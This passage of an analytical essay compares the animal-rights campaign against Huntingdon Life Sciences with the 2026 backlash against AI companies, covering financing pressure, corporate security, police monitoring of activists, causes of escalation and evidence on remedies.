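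The direct costs of the campaign were small. In 2000 Huntingdon wrote off $1.8 million spent on loan extensions and failed refinancing plans, about 1.9% of that year's revenue. In 2001 it reported $400,000 in special legal and other costs from the campaign, about 0.4% of revenue. A company can bear such costs for years, but it can't survive if a large loan falls due and nobody will renew it.

Even the rescuer did not stay long. Stephens sold all its interests in the company in February 2002, 13 months after stepping in.

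According to the annual report, Huntingdon's shares stayed on the London exchange until January 2002, when its new American parent company was taking over. Accounts of the campaign often date the loss of the listing to March 2001, when Huntingdon's last London brokers withdrew. Baker and his colleagues considered the United States "a more hospitable corporate environment", partly because of its privacy rules.

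### A bank account from the government

Most of Huntingdon's financial backers had cut their ties by the summer of 2001. The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* names Royal Bank of Scotland, Barclays and Credit Suisse First Boston among them. No commercial bank in Britain would handle the company's payments, so the Department of Trade and Industry let Huntingdon put more than £100 million a year in receipts and payments through one of the department's own accounts at the Bank of England.

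"Bail out" overstates what the government did. Trade secretary Patricia Hewitt told Parliament that Huntingdon would get no overdraft or other financial support and would pay the direct costs of the service, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of debates. A week later, a Treasury minister added that Huntingdon was not a customer of the Bank of England (Hansard for 19 July).

The timing of the offer may have mattered more than the account. Hewitt explained in another Hansard answer that her department had agreed, when the company refinanced its debt in January, to provide banking if necessary. A lender takes less risk if it knows that ministers won't let the borrower lose its bank.

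The insurance broker Marsh left next, after activists demonstrated outside its offices. In 2002 the government insured Huntingdon worldwide itself. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* describes this as the first time a British government had insured a commercial company, apart from terrorism cover. Activists also protested at the offices of Deloitte, the auditor, and Huntingdon's parent took so long to find a replacement that it only just met the deadline for its annual report (Accountancy Age's *Huntingdon parent escapes penalties*).

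Hewitt had told Parliament in 2001 that the government did not intend to become a "supplier of last resort" for companies in temporary difficulties, but it had become one for Huntingdon. Times Higher Education reported that she later said the aim was to protect the company from "criminal intimidation and assault" against its staff and the businesses around it.

### Why secondary targeting came so close

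Huntingdon was a minor customer of much larger companies. If a bank earned 2% a year on the £22.6 million loan, it made about £450,000, which is very little to a bank with billions in income. Its executives would presumably have given that up to spare their staff visits from masked strangers. SHAC therefore only had to do enough harm to a bank or broker to outweigh a small profit.

It did have to persuade all of them. Suppose each possible provider of a service refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* refuse is then *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 95%, a company with five possible lenders has a 77% chance of finding none willing, but with 40 the chance falls to 13%. So having few possible backers is a serious weakness even when each one is no more likely to refuse.

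In practice, one company's refusal to give in depended on the others', because each company that withdrew left the campaign free to concentrate on the rest. The clearest case is the American market in the parent company's shares. Market makers are dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a share so that others can trade it. The parent company's lawyer, Mark Bibi, told senators in October 2005 that more than 40 of them had given in, along with gardeners and even the company's own security firm (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Eco-Terrorism Specifically Examining Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty ("SHAC")*, 2008).

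Only one dealer, Skip Boruchin of Legacy Trading, a small Oklahoma company, still traded the shares consistently. He testified to over three years of threats and damage to his home and office. The harassment extended to his 90-year-old mother, who lived in an assisted living residence. He kept trading because he thought nobody had a right to make him stop. A campaign that has driven off dozens of firms can fail because one person refuses to give in, though that person suffers greatly.

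The British government was a more lasting exception. It didn't need the commission, and withdrawing would have looked like surrendering to criminals. Without its help, Huntingdon would probably have had to leave Britain or close.

### The listing that stopped at breakfast

Life Sciences Research expected to join the New York Stock Exchange on 7 September 2005. Its executives were having breakfast in the exchange's dining room when officials told them that the listing was off for now, without giving a reason (Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Delays Listing for Target of Activists*). Brian Cass, Huntingdon's chief executive, had described the listing as a reward for "significant growth in revenues, earnings and market capitalization", in a statement quoted by Pincock, in *Animal extremists get company delisted?*

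Bibi was certain that the animal-rights campaign was the motive, because the exchange's officials asked him about nothing else in the next hour. Richard Bernard, the exchange's general counsel, did not confirm this. He told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the exchange had announced its decision before it had what it needed to make one, and he apologized to Bibi. Nobody at the hearing offered another convincing explanation for a postponement within minutes of the first trade.

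The shares began trading on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the same group, on 22 December 2006. An American jury had convicted six SHAC activists that March, and President George W. Bush had signed a law against this kind of targeting less than four weeks before trading began. The convictions may have reassured the exchange. The company had also grown, which made its business more attractive. In January 2009, a British court jailed seven more activists, including SHAC's three leaders, for between four and eleven years.

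### What did survival cost?

Huntingdon's sales recovered. Its parent's annual report for 2008 shows revenue of $242.4 million, two and a half times as much as in 2000, and 1,648 employees, up from 1,315. Revenue grew by about 12% a year, helped a little by a stronger pound. This roughly kept pace with the market, which the company had estimated in 2001 was growing by 10–15% a year. Total revenue therefore shows no sign that SHAC drove customers away for long.

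Investors were harder to win back. In January 2008, an anonymous member of an investors' forum calculated that the company's shares cost 14.5 times its annual earnings per share, compared with 35 times for similar companies (utah1009, 2008, *Life Sciences Research LSR*). At the higher ratio, a $20.50 share would have cost about $49. The poster was recommending the shares and had a reason to make them look cheap, and the company's debts probably explain part of the gap. But the company also warned in its annual report that pressure from extremists could depress its share price and make its loans hard to renew.

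The company relied heavily on Baker. In 2000 he agreed to lend it up to £2 million. In 2005 a company he controlled bought its three laboratories for $40 million and leased them back to it. The sale paid off the £22.6 million debt that had nearly closed the company. In 2009 he bought the whole company, so activists no longer had public shareholders to frighten. It took the name Envigo in 2015, after a merger, and in 2019 sold its testing business to Covance, which the 2001 annual report had listed as a competitor.

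Huntingdon therefore needed one committed investor and one committed government to stay open. An equally unpopular company with neither might well have closed, as the Hill Grove cat farm did.

### Half a day of Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), which draws on a securities filing of 2 November. At that rate, the company takes in as much every twelve or thirteen hours as Huntingdon did in all of 2000.

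| Measure | Huntingdon, 2000 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $96 million in the year | $17 billion in the quarter |
| Operating loss | $1.7 million | $567 million |
| Operating loss as a share of revenue | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Net loss | $9.8 million | $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge |
| Largest financial obligation | £22.6 million loan due in January 2001 | About $895 billion in future spending commitments |

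Surprisingly, the third row shows that Huntingdon lost less per dollar of sales than Anthropic did. Profitability evidently doesn't explain why Huntingdon struggled to stay open while Anthropic can plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The difference is that investors wanted to finance Anthropic. IBTimes UK put its value at $1.7 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026.

Its suppliers also have much more to lose. Most of the $895 billion is for computing and infrastructure. If the suppliers keep a tenth as profit, they stand to earn about $90 billion from this one customer. A threat that persuades a bank to give up £450,000 a year is unlikely to persuade a chip maker or a cloud company to give up its share of that profit.

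The largest cloud companies depend even less on any one lender or customer. Amazon's $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 is more than 2,000 times Huntingdon's annual revenue. Google and Microsoft also fund their data centers with income from their other large businesses.

SHAC's allies once tried similar pressure on a company nearer to this size. In May 2006 an anonymous group said it would write to all 170,000 small shareholders of the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline, warning them to sell. The BBC found that at least 50 had received the letter. The company obtained an injunction, and no mass sale followed. It is much easier to frighten a few dozen brokers who deal in a tiny company's shares than everyone who owns part of a giant one.

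### Do AI companies also live on confidence?

Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Huntingdon's total borrowings in 2000, about $85 million, were less than one year's revenue. By this measure Anthropic is far more stretched. The comparison is a little unfair because the commitments are promises to spend over many years, not a debt due on one day. Anthropic's revenue was also still growing by about 47% a quarter. But Anthropic needs that growth to meet its commitments, and it will probably need investors too.

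Richer companies have also borrowed. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in one offering in October 2025. If lenders lost faith in AI, companies with other large businesses could slow down and wait, while those that depend on selling AI would have fewer choices.

Investors did become nervous in the fall of 2026. The Nasdaq, an American share index that includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*.

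*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reports that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. The last worry suggests that lawful opposition can already affect what AI companies are worth. None of the three concerned an attack, so investors can lose confidence for reasons unrelated to militants. Huntingdon's shares fell by more than 90% when it had both financial problems and activists working against it.

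Anthropic's ownership structure would also leave frightened shareholders able to do little except sell. A trust elects most of the board, and a company of the seven co-founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Baker gave Huntingdon similar protection, but only by buying the company after a decade of trouble.

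### Guards, analysts and job adverts

The older targets mostly improvised their security after the first attacks. Huntingdon's security firm dropped it as a client. Universities have open campuses and many small buildings, and Oxford needed an injunction and years of government-funded policing to finish its laboratory.

Large AI companies have built permanent security departments. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, a 2026 job advert, describes a team that handles intelligence, executive protection, investigations, event security and crisis management. The advert says the team is growing quickly as the company's "footprint, public profile, and threat surface all expand". An earlier advert, *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, shows that Anthropic was recruiting for a protective services program by November 2025, months before the attack on Sam Altman's home. A third, *Security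 Development Project Specialist*, concerns security at the offices Anthropic is opening around the world.

Job adverts show what a company wants, which may be more than it has. Disclosed spending is better evidence. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Meta had spent more than $27 million on protecting Mark Zuckerberg in 2024. That is about 70 times the special costs Huntingdon reported from SHAC's campaign in 2001, though the figures cover different things and prices have risen since.

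AI executives as rich as Altman can pay for guards and move house if necessary, although money did not prevent the attack on his home. Huntingdon's managers and most university scientists had to keep living at addresses their attackers knew.

### Is Anthropic watching activists?

Security staff trying to prevent an attack have to look for signs of one, and some of the people they notice will be peaceful critics. Boguslaw (2026) argued in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, published by the American Prospect in September 2026, that Anthropic was monitoring opponents of rapid AI development. He described a "pre-crime" approach, which in some cases meant reporting suspects to the police before any crime had occurred. He thought this contradicted Anthropic's efforts to present itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI.

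Part of his evidence is an Anthropic advert that lists "activism" beside terrorism, crime and insider risk among the threats that the company's intelligence staff should identify, assess and track.

Boguslaw also quotes a 2025 podcast in which Anthropic's security managers discussed Samdesk, a company that alerts customers to events that might affect them. About an hour in advance, Samdesk had told Anthropic that organizers had moved a protest forward, so the security team could keep a visiting executive away from the crowd. One manager described the goal as "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management".

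This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) has an equally alarming title, but its text notes that the podcast doesn't show that Anthropic can predict who will commit crimes, or that anyone investigated the protesters or reported them to the police. There is also no evidence that the company used Claude, its own AI, to watch them. Its policy forbids customers from using its products for predictive policing. Anthropic did not reply to Boguslaw, although Ulaş's Turkish news report *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (2026) says the company rejects the allegations.

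Keeping an executive away from a protest is ordinary caution. After a man allegedly carried a list of AI executives' addresses to San Francisco, a company would be negligent not to look for threats. But "activism" is a poor label in a list of threats, because nearly all activism is lawful. An employee worried about AI who sees "activism" and "insider risk" together might hesitate to talk to PauseAI.

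Attackers are also hard to identify in advance because they are so rare. Suppose 10,000 people post angry messages about an AI company and one of them will turn violent. A system that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else would probably flag that person, but it would also flag about 100 harmless people, so each person flagged would have less than a 1% chance of being the attacker. That may justify reading someone's public posts more closely, but hardly calling the police.

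### What does the state want from AI?

No government needed the restaurant that burned at Vail, and most university laboratories helped the state only in a general way, by contributing to science. Huntingdon was an exception because the law required safety tests before companies could sell new drugs, and ministers feared that drug companies would leave Britain if militants closed its largest testing laboratory. Hewitt told Parliament that the government was determined to keep "vital research and safety testing" going. Huntingdon therefore had a powerful protector before AI companies did, though the state has stronger reasons to protect AI.

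Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the American military's Maven targeting system reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in one disastrous strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A government that uses a company's product in a war has a reason to protect its buildings and staff.

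A government that wants to protect AI technology won't necessarily protect any one AI company. In early 2026 the Department of Defense and Anthropic fell out publicly because the company refused to let the military use its tools for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Boguslaw reports that the tension seems to have eased and that Anthropic has been hiring for "national security sales". But the department could turn to a rival, whereas British ministers in 2001 had no equivalent to Huntingdon. The Pentagon would probably let a struggling AI company fail if another could do the same work, unless sabotage was the cause, because allowing that would encourage more sabotage.

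Boguslaw sees the monitoring of activists as part of Anthropic's renewed interest in national security. He may be right, but the attacks of April 2026 are enough to explain the hiring.

The state's interest in AI companies makes them safer from small groups, but close ties to the military also expose them to attacks by other states, a threat Huntingdon never faced. Iran, for example, attacked Amazon's data centers.

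### People outside the guarded buildings

Executive protection doesn't cover most employees. When a man allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff in November 2025, the company told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo, according to Wired. The advice was sensible, but it shows how little an employer can do to protect thousands of people once they go home.

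Local officials have even fewer resources. Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councilman whose home someone shot at, neither worked for an AI company nor earned an AI executive's salary. Boruchin was similarly peripheral to the Huntingdon dispute. He did no animal testing, and activists pursued him because stronger firms had already left.

Research on terrorism suggests that guarding one kind of target can move attacks to another. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings, but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased, as did assassinations. Studies of ordinary crime are more encouraging. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention and found signs of displacement in only about a quarter of their observations. About as often, the benefits spread to unprotected places.

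Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that guards stop eight of ten would-be attackers from reaching executives, and that half of those eight choose less protected people instead while the other half give up. The total falls from ten attacks to six, but four of the six are now against less protected people. An attacker who objects to a whole industry may be more likely to switch targets than one who personally hates a particular executive.

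AI companies could easily afford to protect the officials who vote on their data centers. But residents already suspect that developers have too much influence over their councils, and a councilman with company bodyguards would confirm that suspicion. The police or the city would therefore have to provide the protection, and they have much less money.

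## What do the earlier campaigns still teach about escalation, policing and lawful protest?

Guards deal with people who have already decided to attack. The earlier campaigns also offer evidence about what pushes people to attack and how governments react when they do. Much of this evidence applies to data centers as well as kennels.

### Do people turn violent when lawful routes close?

Researchers who study political violence often argue that people with a grievance become more dangerous once they think voting, suing and protesting are useless. In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026), the terrorism scholar who proposed the accountability gap, calls this belief the most consistent precondition for escalation. He thinks it is spreading among opponents of AI, partly because companies lobby against rules that voters want. One of his examples is the industry's campaign, which OpenAI joined,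 for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws.

At a 1977 protest against the Superphénix nuclear reactor in France, police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100, and parts of a peaceful antinuclear movement then turned to sabotage. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared antinuclear conflicts in several countries and found that governments avoided the worst escalation when they talked to opponents early and made concessions. But governments may find it easier to make concessions to movements that are already mild, so some of the difference could have existed before any talks began.

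The Luddites fit the argument too. They broke nearly 1,000 knitting frames in three months, at a time when most workers could not vote and the law banned trade unions.

The evidence from eco-sabotage is more mixed. The fires at Vail came only after the resort had its approvals, so opponents could reasonably think they had run out of lawful options. But the ELF's founders left Earth First! because it was becoming more moderate, and French activists were still destroying crop trials years after Europe had stopped approving new GM crops. In Britain, SHAC started between two victories for animal-rights campaigners, the government's ending of cosmetics testing on animals in 1998 and its ban on fur farming in 2000.

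A defender of the argument can reply that these militants wanted much more than governments were offering, so they still had no political route to their actual goal. That is true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because no parliament in the world would agree to a demand such as ending all animal research immediately.

Applied to AI, the argument seems to imply that data centers will provoke less violence than fears of extinction, because residents keep winning votes and planning decisions against data centers, while no government has offered anything close to a worldwide ban to people worried about extinction. Only one American attack has been linked to each issue, which is too few to test the prediction. The shooting at Ron Gibson's home came less than a week after he supported a data center that residents were already protesting, so a local defeat may have mattered more to the shooter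 than victories elsewhere.

Officials can also make a lawful route feel closed when it isn't. The Blaze's opinion column *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* describes a February 2026 town hall about a proposed data center in Claremore, Oklahoma, where a farmer named Darren Blanchard ran a few seconds over his three minutes. He stopped, then walked up to give the city manager a written copy of his remarks, and police arrested him for trespassing. The police may tell the story differently. Most people who feel badly treated at a meeting complain, sue or vote against the council, but neighbors who watch an arrest like that may think twice about speaking at the next one.

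### Would personal crisis explain the lone attackers better?

The main rival explanation starts with the attacker's private life. HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization*, another opinion piece, suggests that many people who lose work to AI won't blame AI. They may instead blame immigrants, corporations or the government, and work through their shame and anger with a chatbot that rarely disagrees. Police can't see this happening the way they can watch a public movement.

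Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, fits this account at least as well as the first. His lawyer says he was psychotic, and he allegedly modeled himself on Luigi Mangione, who had no connection with AI. A warehouse fire in Ontario, California, in the same month suggests that Mangione can be a model for people with different causes. Federal prosecutors allege that Chamel Abdulkarim, an employee, filmed himself setting the fire and complained to his Instagram followers about his wages. In a phone call, he allegedly compared the fire to the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Veilleux-Lepage, who describes the case, accepts that it isn't strictly an AI case.

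Online approval of violence is common, but it poorly predicts who will act. A week after the UnitedHealthcare killing, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 told pollsters it was completely or somewhat acceptable, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. Jordyn Abrams, writing for GNET, cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This could be because some people are frightened and angry about most things. If so, calming them about AI would change little.

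Support for violence can also fall while attacks rise. In June 2026, Abrams wrote that the trend toward anti-technology violence was accelerating. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have surveyed Americans about political violence since 2022, and *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports that support for it was lower in mid-2026. Both could be right, since a handful of attackers is too small a group to show up in a survey.

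The two explanations are mostly about different questions. Closed channels might explain why one cause or town has more violence than another, while personal crisis might explain why one resident out of thousands picks up a gun. A researcher could test the first explanation by using the hundreds of recorded data center disputes to compare how many threats officials received after approving projects and after refusing them. If refusals are followed by just as many threats, from developers' supporters or anyone else, that would count against the explanation. Researchers would learn little from this comparison about fear of extinction, because no council can vote on that.

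### What the earlier attacks did to lawful activists

The second lesson is that attacks lead to laws and surveillance that affect people who attacked nobody. The historical evidence for this is stronger than for the first lesson.

In March 2006, US prosecutors won convictions against the six SHAC activists under the 1992 Animal Enterprise Protection Act. That November, Congress replaced it with the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. The new law applies to anyone who sets out to damage or interfere with an animal business and intentionally damages property or makes someone reasonably fear death or serious injury. To counter secondary targeting, it also protects people and companies connected with the business. It exempts lawful boycotts and protected speech.

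Those exemptions did not prevent a doubtful prosecution. In 2009, federal prosecutors charged four Californians under the Act over protests at the homes of university researchers. The allegations included chanting, marching and writing in chalk on the sidewalk. A judge dismissed the case in 2010 because the indictment didn't specify what each defendant had done. Five other activists sued, saying that the law scared them away from lawful protest, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that their fear of prosecution was too speculative. The courts limited the law's harm to protesters, but someone deciding whether to join a protest might notice the word "terrorism" in its title and never read the exemptions.

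The ELF prosecutions dealt with much more serious crimes. In 2007, an Oregon court sentenced ten people from the Operation Backfire case to between three and thirteen years. Marius Mason received nearly 22 years in 2009 for crimes that included the fire at Michigan State University. Most of these defendants admitted setting fires, so it is hard to call their convictions repression. Eric McDavid's case is more troubling. A court gave him almost 20 years in 2008 for plotting attacks, and he went free in 2015 after the government conceded it had not given his lawyers documents about the FBI informant at the center of the case.

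Federal agents also investigated organizations that did nothing like this. In 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's investigations of PETA, Greenpeace and several other advocacy groups. He found no evidence that the FBI had chosen them for their views. But agents had opened or prolonged some investigations on weak grounds, and had classified nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism.

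### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026, *WIRED* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. Some use the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which appears in none of the FBI's or DHS's public reports on domestic extremism, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into...*. Analysts in New York wrote that within five years, disruption from AI could lead to large protests that "devolve into civil unrest" and violence.

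The label covers people as different as Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI and links to several killings, and residents who complain about data centers at town halls and budget meetings. Several fusion centers were following those meetings.

A center in Northern Virginia listed "observation" and "photography" of data centers as suspicious activities, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). An attacker might well photograph a site first, but so might a journalist, or a resident who wanted to show the council how close it was to a school.

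A report from Western Pennsylvania named foreign states, criminals, "homegrown violent extremists" and environmental extremists as possible threats to data centers, and also covered cryptocurrency mining and front companies (SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026)). It isn't clear how a local police officer could use such a long list.

The Philadelphia bulletin that Sledge and Biddle published a week later shows more clearly how analysts reach such conclusions. Officers had "medium confidence" that data centers in the region might face physical or cyber attacks, but admitted they had no specific information about any plan. Their examples included an unnamed user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme, and references to the fictional war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. They also treated "disruptive First Amendment activity"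 as an indicator of risk, although the First Amendment protects such activity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest...* (2026) adds that some users had discussed visiting data centers with explosives, which any police force would want to know about.

Spencer Reynolds, a civil rights lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told *WIRED* that suspicious activity reports are "incredibly unreliable" and let officers read their own biases into the facts. He worries that the new label will spread to ordinary opponents of the industry. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023) had already complained to DHS about its use of the term "domestic violent extremist", arguing that vague terms and lax standards contributed to worrying arrests of people who opposed a police training center in Atlanta.

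In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologized because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

Philadelphia's officers wrote their bulletin on 4 December 2025, four months before the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco. That timing complicates the usual version of this lesson, in which militants attack and the state then overreacts. Agencies already had the fusion centers, the vocabulary and the habit of watching protesters, so threatening posts and news reports were enough to make them act. Nonviolence alone did not keep AI's critics out of police files, although more attacks would presumably put more of them there.

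### How far could the monitoring go?

Developments later in 2026 suggest that the authorities are interested in more than sabotage, but the evidence is uneven. In September, the Justice Department told "citizens and noncitizens" that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, infers that the notice targets opponents of AI, since President Trump had begun calling their opposition a Chinese conspiracy two days earlier. This reading is plausible, but the notice identifies no particular protests.

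Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports a push to designate AI as critical infrastructure, the category that includes dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals. Companies and federal agencies could then exchange more information, and his unnamed sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of critics. The proposal he describes in most detail comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which usually campaigns for stricter regulation of AI. The group argues that nearly every other critical sector now depends on AI. That is a reasonable argument for better security, and people can accept it without wanting critics watched. Whether the designation would lead to more surveillance of critics anyway depends on the rules for sharing information.

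Opponents of Flock, a company that sells license-plate cameras to police, are a closer parallel. Some have destroyed the cameras, while others campaign lawfully against them. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* reports that police documents show agencies monitoring the campaigners and trying to connect them with the vandals. AI activists should expect the same if sabotage of data centers becomes common.

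The same reporter, Daniel Boguslaw, wrote the *WIRED* article and both American Prospect articles, and helped obtain the Flock documents. The documents are official, so this is no reason to doubt that they exist. But he chose which of more than 1,000 pages to write about, and reports that dismissed a threat or told officers to leave protesters alone would have been less newsworthy.

### The case for watching early

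Officials have a better case than their critics usually acknowledge. The posts officials read are public. Sergeant Eric Gripp, speaking for the Philadelphia police, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and don't characterize lawful speech as criminal. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates individuals who commit or intend violence. If analysts waited for an attack before learning about a new kind of grievance, they would learn about it too late to protect the victims of that attack.

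The warnings have also proved partly right. Analysts in Philadelphia expected violence over AI, and within four months attackers had targeted two American homes. But the analysts had expected extremists to target data centers, so an agency that acted on their bulletin would have sent its patrols to the wrong places.

The strongest claim in the documents comes from the Northern Virginia center, which reported that anti-government extremists had carried out "pre-operational planning" against data centers. If that refers to a real plot, early monitoring is easy to justify. But SOFX gives no names, dates or arrests, so outsiders can't judge the claim, though officials may have good reasons to keep an open investigation secret.

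Accounts of a plot can also become simpler when retold. In June 2026, the FBI said it had stopped a plan to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones. According to The National, the Justice Department considers opposition to AI data centers one of the motives. Abrams gives a narrower account of the evidence, in which an affidavit alleges that one suspect had recently been in contact with a group whose grievances included data centers' use of water. Someone counting attacks over AI could include the case based on the first account and exclude it based on the second.

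LaSota's group is a doubtful example too. Its alleged victims include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, and none is known to have worked on AI. The case shows that people with extreme beliefs about AI can be dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence of who will attack the AI industry.

### Who obeys a rule against harming people?

The ALF and the ELF had no membership lists, so anyone who followed a group's guidelines could claim an attack in its name. Under both sets of guidelines, activists were to inflict economic damage on those who profited from harming animals or the environment, expose that harm, and take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or nonhuman. A cell that broke the guidelines lost the right to use the group's name, at least in theory, and could expect the group's spokespeople to disown it.

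This was the only sanction available, and it seems to have had some effect. The absence of deaths is impressive, but weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each of the 239 arsons and bombings that START counted had a 1% chance of killing someone. The chance of no deaths at all would still be:

0.99²³⁹ ≈ 0.09

That is unlikely but hardly impossible, so the cells could have been running a serious risk each time and been lucky.

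The ALF's record is also clean partly because militants who wanted to hurt people could use another name, and some did. Veilleux-Lepage lists letter bombs and incendiary devices that the Animal Rights Militia and a British group called the Justice Department used against researchers. Robin Webb, for years the ALF's press officer in Britain, said that the ALF's rule on protecting life did not apply to people who acted under those names. Counting only ALF attacks therefore misses some of the violence, even if the same people were involved.

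Some people who used the two groups' own names also disregarded the rule. Activists claimed responsibility in the ALF's name for the 2006 firebomb meant for a UCLA scientist. After burning a Forest Service laboratory in Pennsylvania in 2002, an ELF cell declared that it would "no longer hesitate to pick up the gun" where necessary. No shootings followed, so the rule may have restrained activists more than their rhetoric suggested.

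A group can't deter people by denying them the use of its name if they don't want to use it. The note at Gibson's house was unsigned, and Moreno-Gama allegedly acted for no group. PauseAI and Stop AI have stricter rules than the ELF ever had, but the most they could do to Moreno-Gama was exclude him from their forums.

A movement's norms could still influence outsiders indirectly. Someone who reads its forums for years may come to see violence as shameful and never consider it, though nobody could count such people. But the same person can also easily find the opposite message. Lubrano notes that one online response to the attack on Altman's home was that "this should be a nightly occurrence". A group can and should make its own members behave and say publicly what it thinks of violence, but neither gives the public much reason to expect that a stranger with similar fears will refrain from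 violence.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Lubrano, Abrams and Veilleux-Lepage all want governments to respond to lawful complaints about AI and to stop treating critics as suspects. Abrams's top priorities are regulation and less close ties between officials and technology executives. Lubrano also wants protection for likely victims and backup capacity for infrastructure. Veilleux-Lepage wants a named human to be responsible for every important decision an AI system makes, and a way for people to appeal.

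Regulation alone can't be credited with the decline in violence over mechanization in England. The violence receded after governments introduced labor protections and welfare, though Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that historians dispute the record. But Parliament also made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and hanged some of them. Many of the reforms came decades later.

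The ELF's attacks fell sharply after 2005, when prosecutors broke up its most active network in Operation Backfire, even though Congress had conceded nothing the ELF wanted. SHAC faded in Britain after courts jailed its leaders. The evidence that ordinary criminal enforcement ends such campaigns is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that reform does. That enforcement did not depend on watching protesters, however. The breakthrough in Operation Backfire came when one of the arsonists agreed to record his former friends.

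Veilleux-Lepage told a July panel, which The National covered, that regulation isn't a concession to extremists, though some people worry that new rules would reward the attackers. Veilleux-Lepage also defended New York's temporary halt to new data centers as a way to study their effects on water and the environment. American legislators had filed hundreds of data center bills before either American attack, and those who already supported a bill aren't giving in to violence by voting for it afterward.

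Such a moratorium might reduce anger about water and electricity, but it would do little for someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. That person would want progress toward an international agreement, which no state legislature can provide.

The evidence on engagement with critics is Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements and some polling on trust. Abrams reports that 17% of Americans trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and that 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Low trust may well make violence more tempting. But trust in government has been falling for decades, while American eco-sabotage rose and then fell, so trust can't be the main thing that determines the number of attacks. The Counter Extremism Project recommends open approval processes, disclosure of energy and water use, and a real chance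 to appeal. Councils should do these things whether or not they reduce violence, because residents are entitled to know what a company is building next to them.

Statistics give firmer support to policing that focuses narrowly on violent intent. *Artificial intelligence for intelligence analysis*, a preprint on preventing extremism, concludes that profiling by demographics and ideology has consistently performed poorly, and that most people who engage with extremist content never act on it. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and steps toward action.

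An invented example shows why a combination of signs matters. Suppose that one person in a million is planning an attack, and that a planner is 10 times as likely as anyone else to photograph a data center and 1,000 times as likely to have explicitly threatened someone. Photography alone raises the chance that someone is a planner to about one in 100,000, and a threat alone raises it to about one in 1,000. If the two signs are independent, the chance for someone who shows both is about one in 100, which would justify a visit from the police. Opposing the data center barely raises the chance, because in many towns most people oppose it.

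Veilleux-Lepage warns strongly against treating criticism of AI as extremism, but some of his own advice conflicts with this. He suggests that practitioners track "displacement framing, accountability language, and status-threat discourse" across the political spectrum. People use accountability language when they ask who is responsible for a decision. A researcher could study it in anonymous data without harming anyone, but a police department that searched for it would end up with a list of people who write to their councils.

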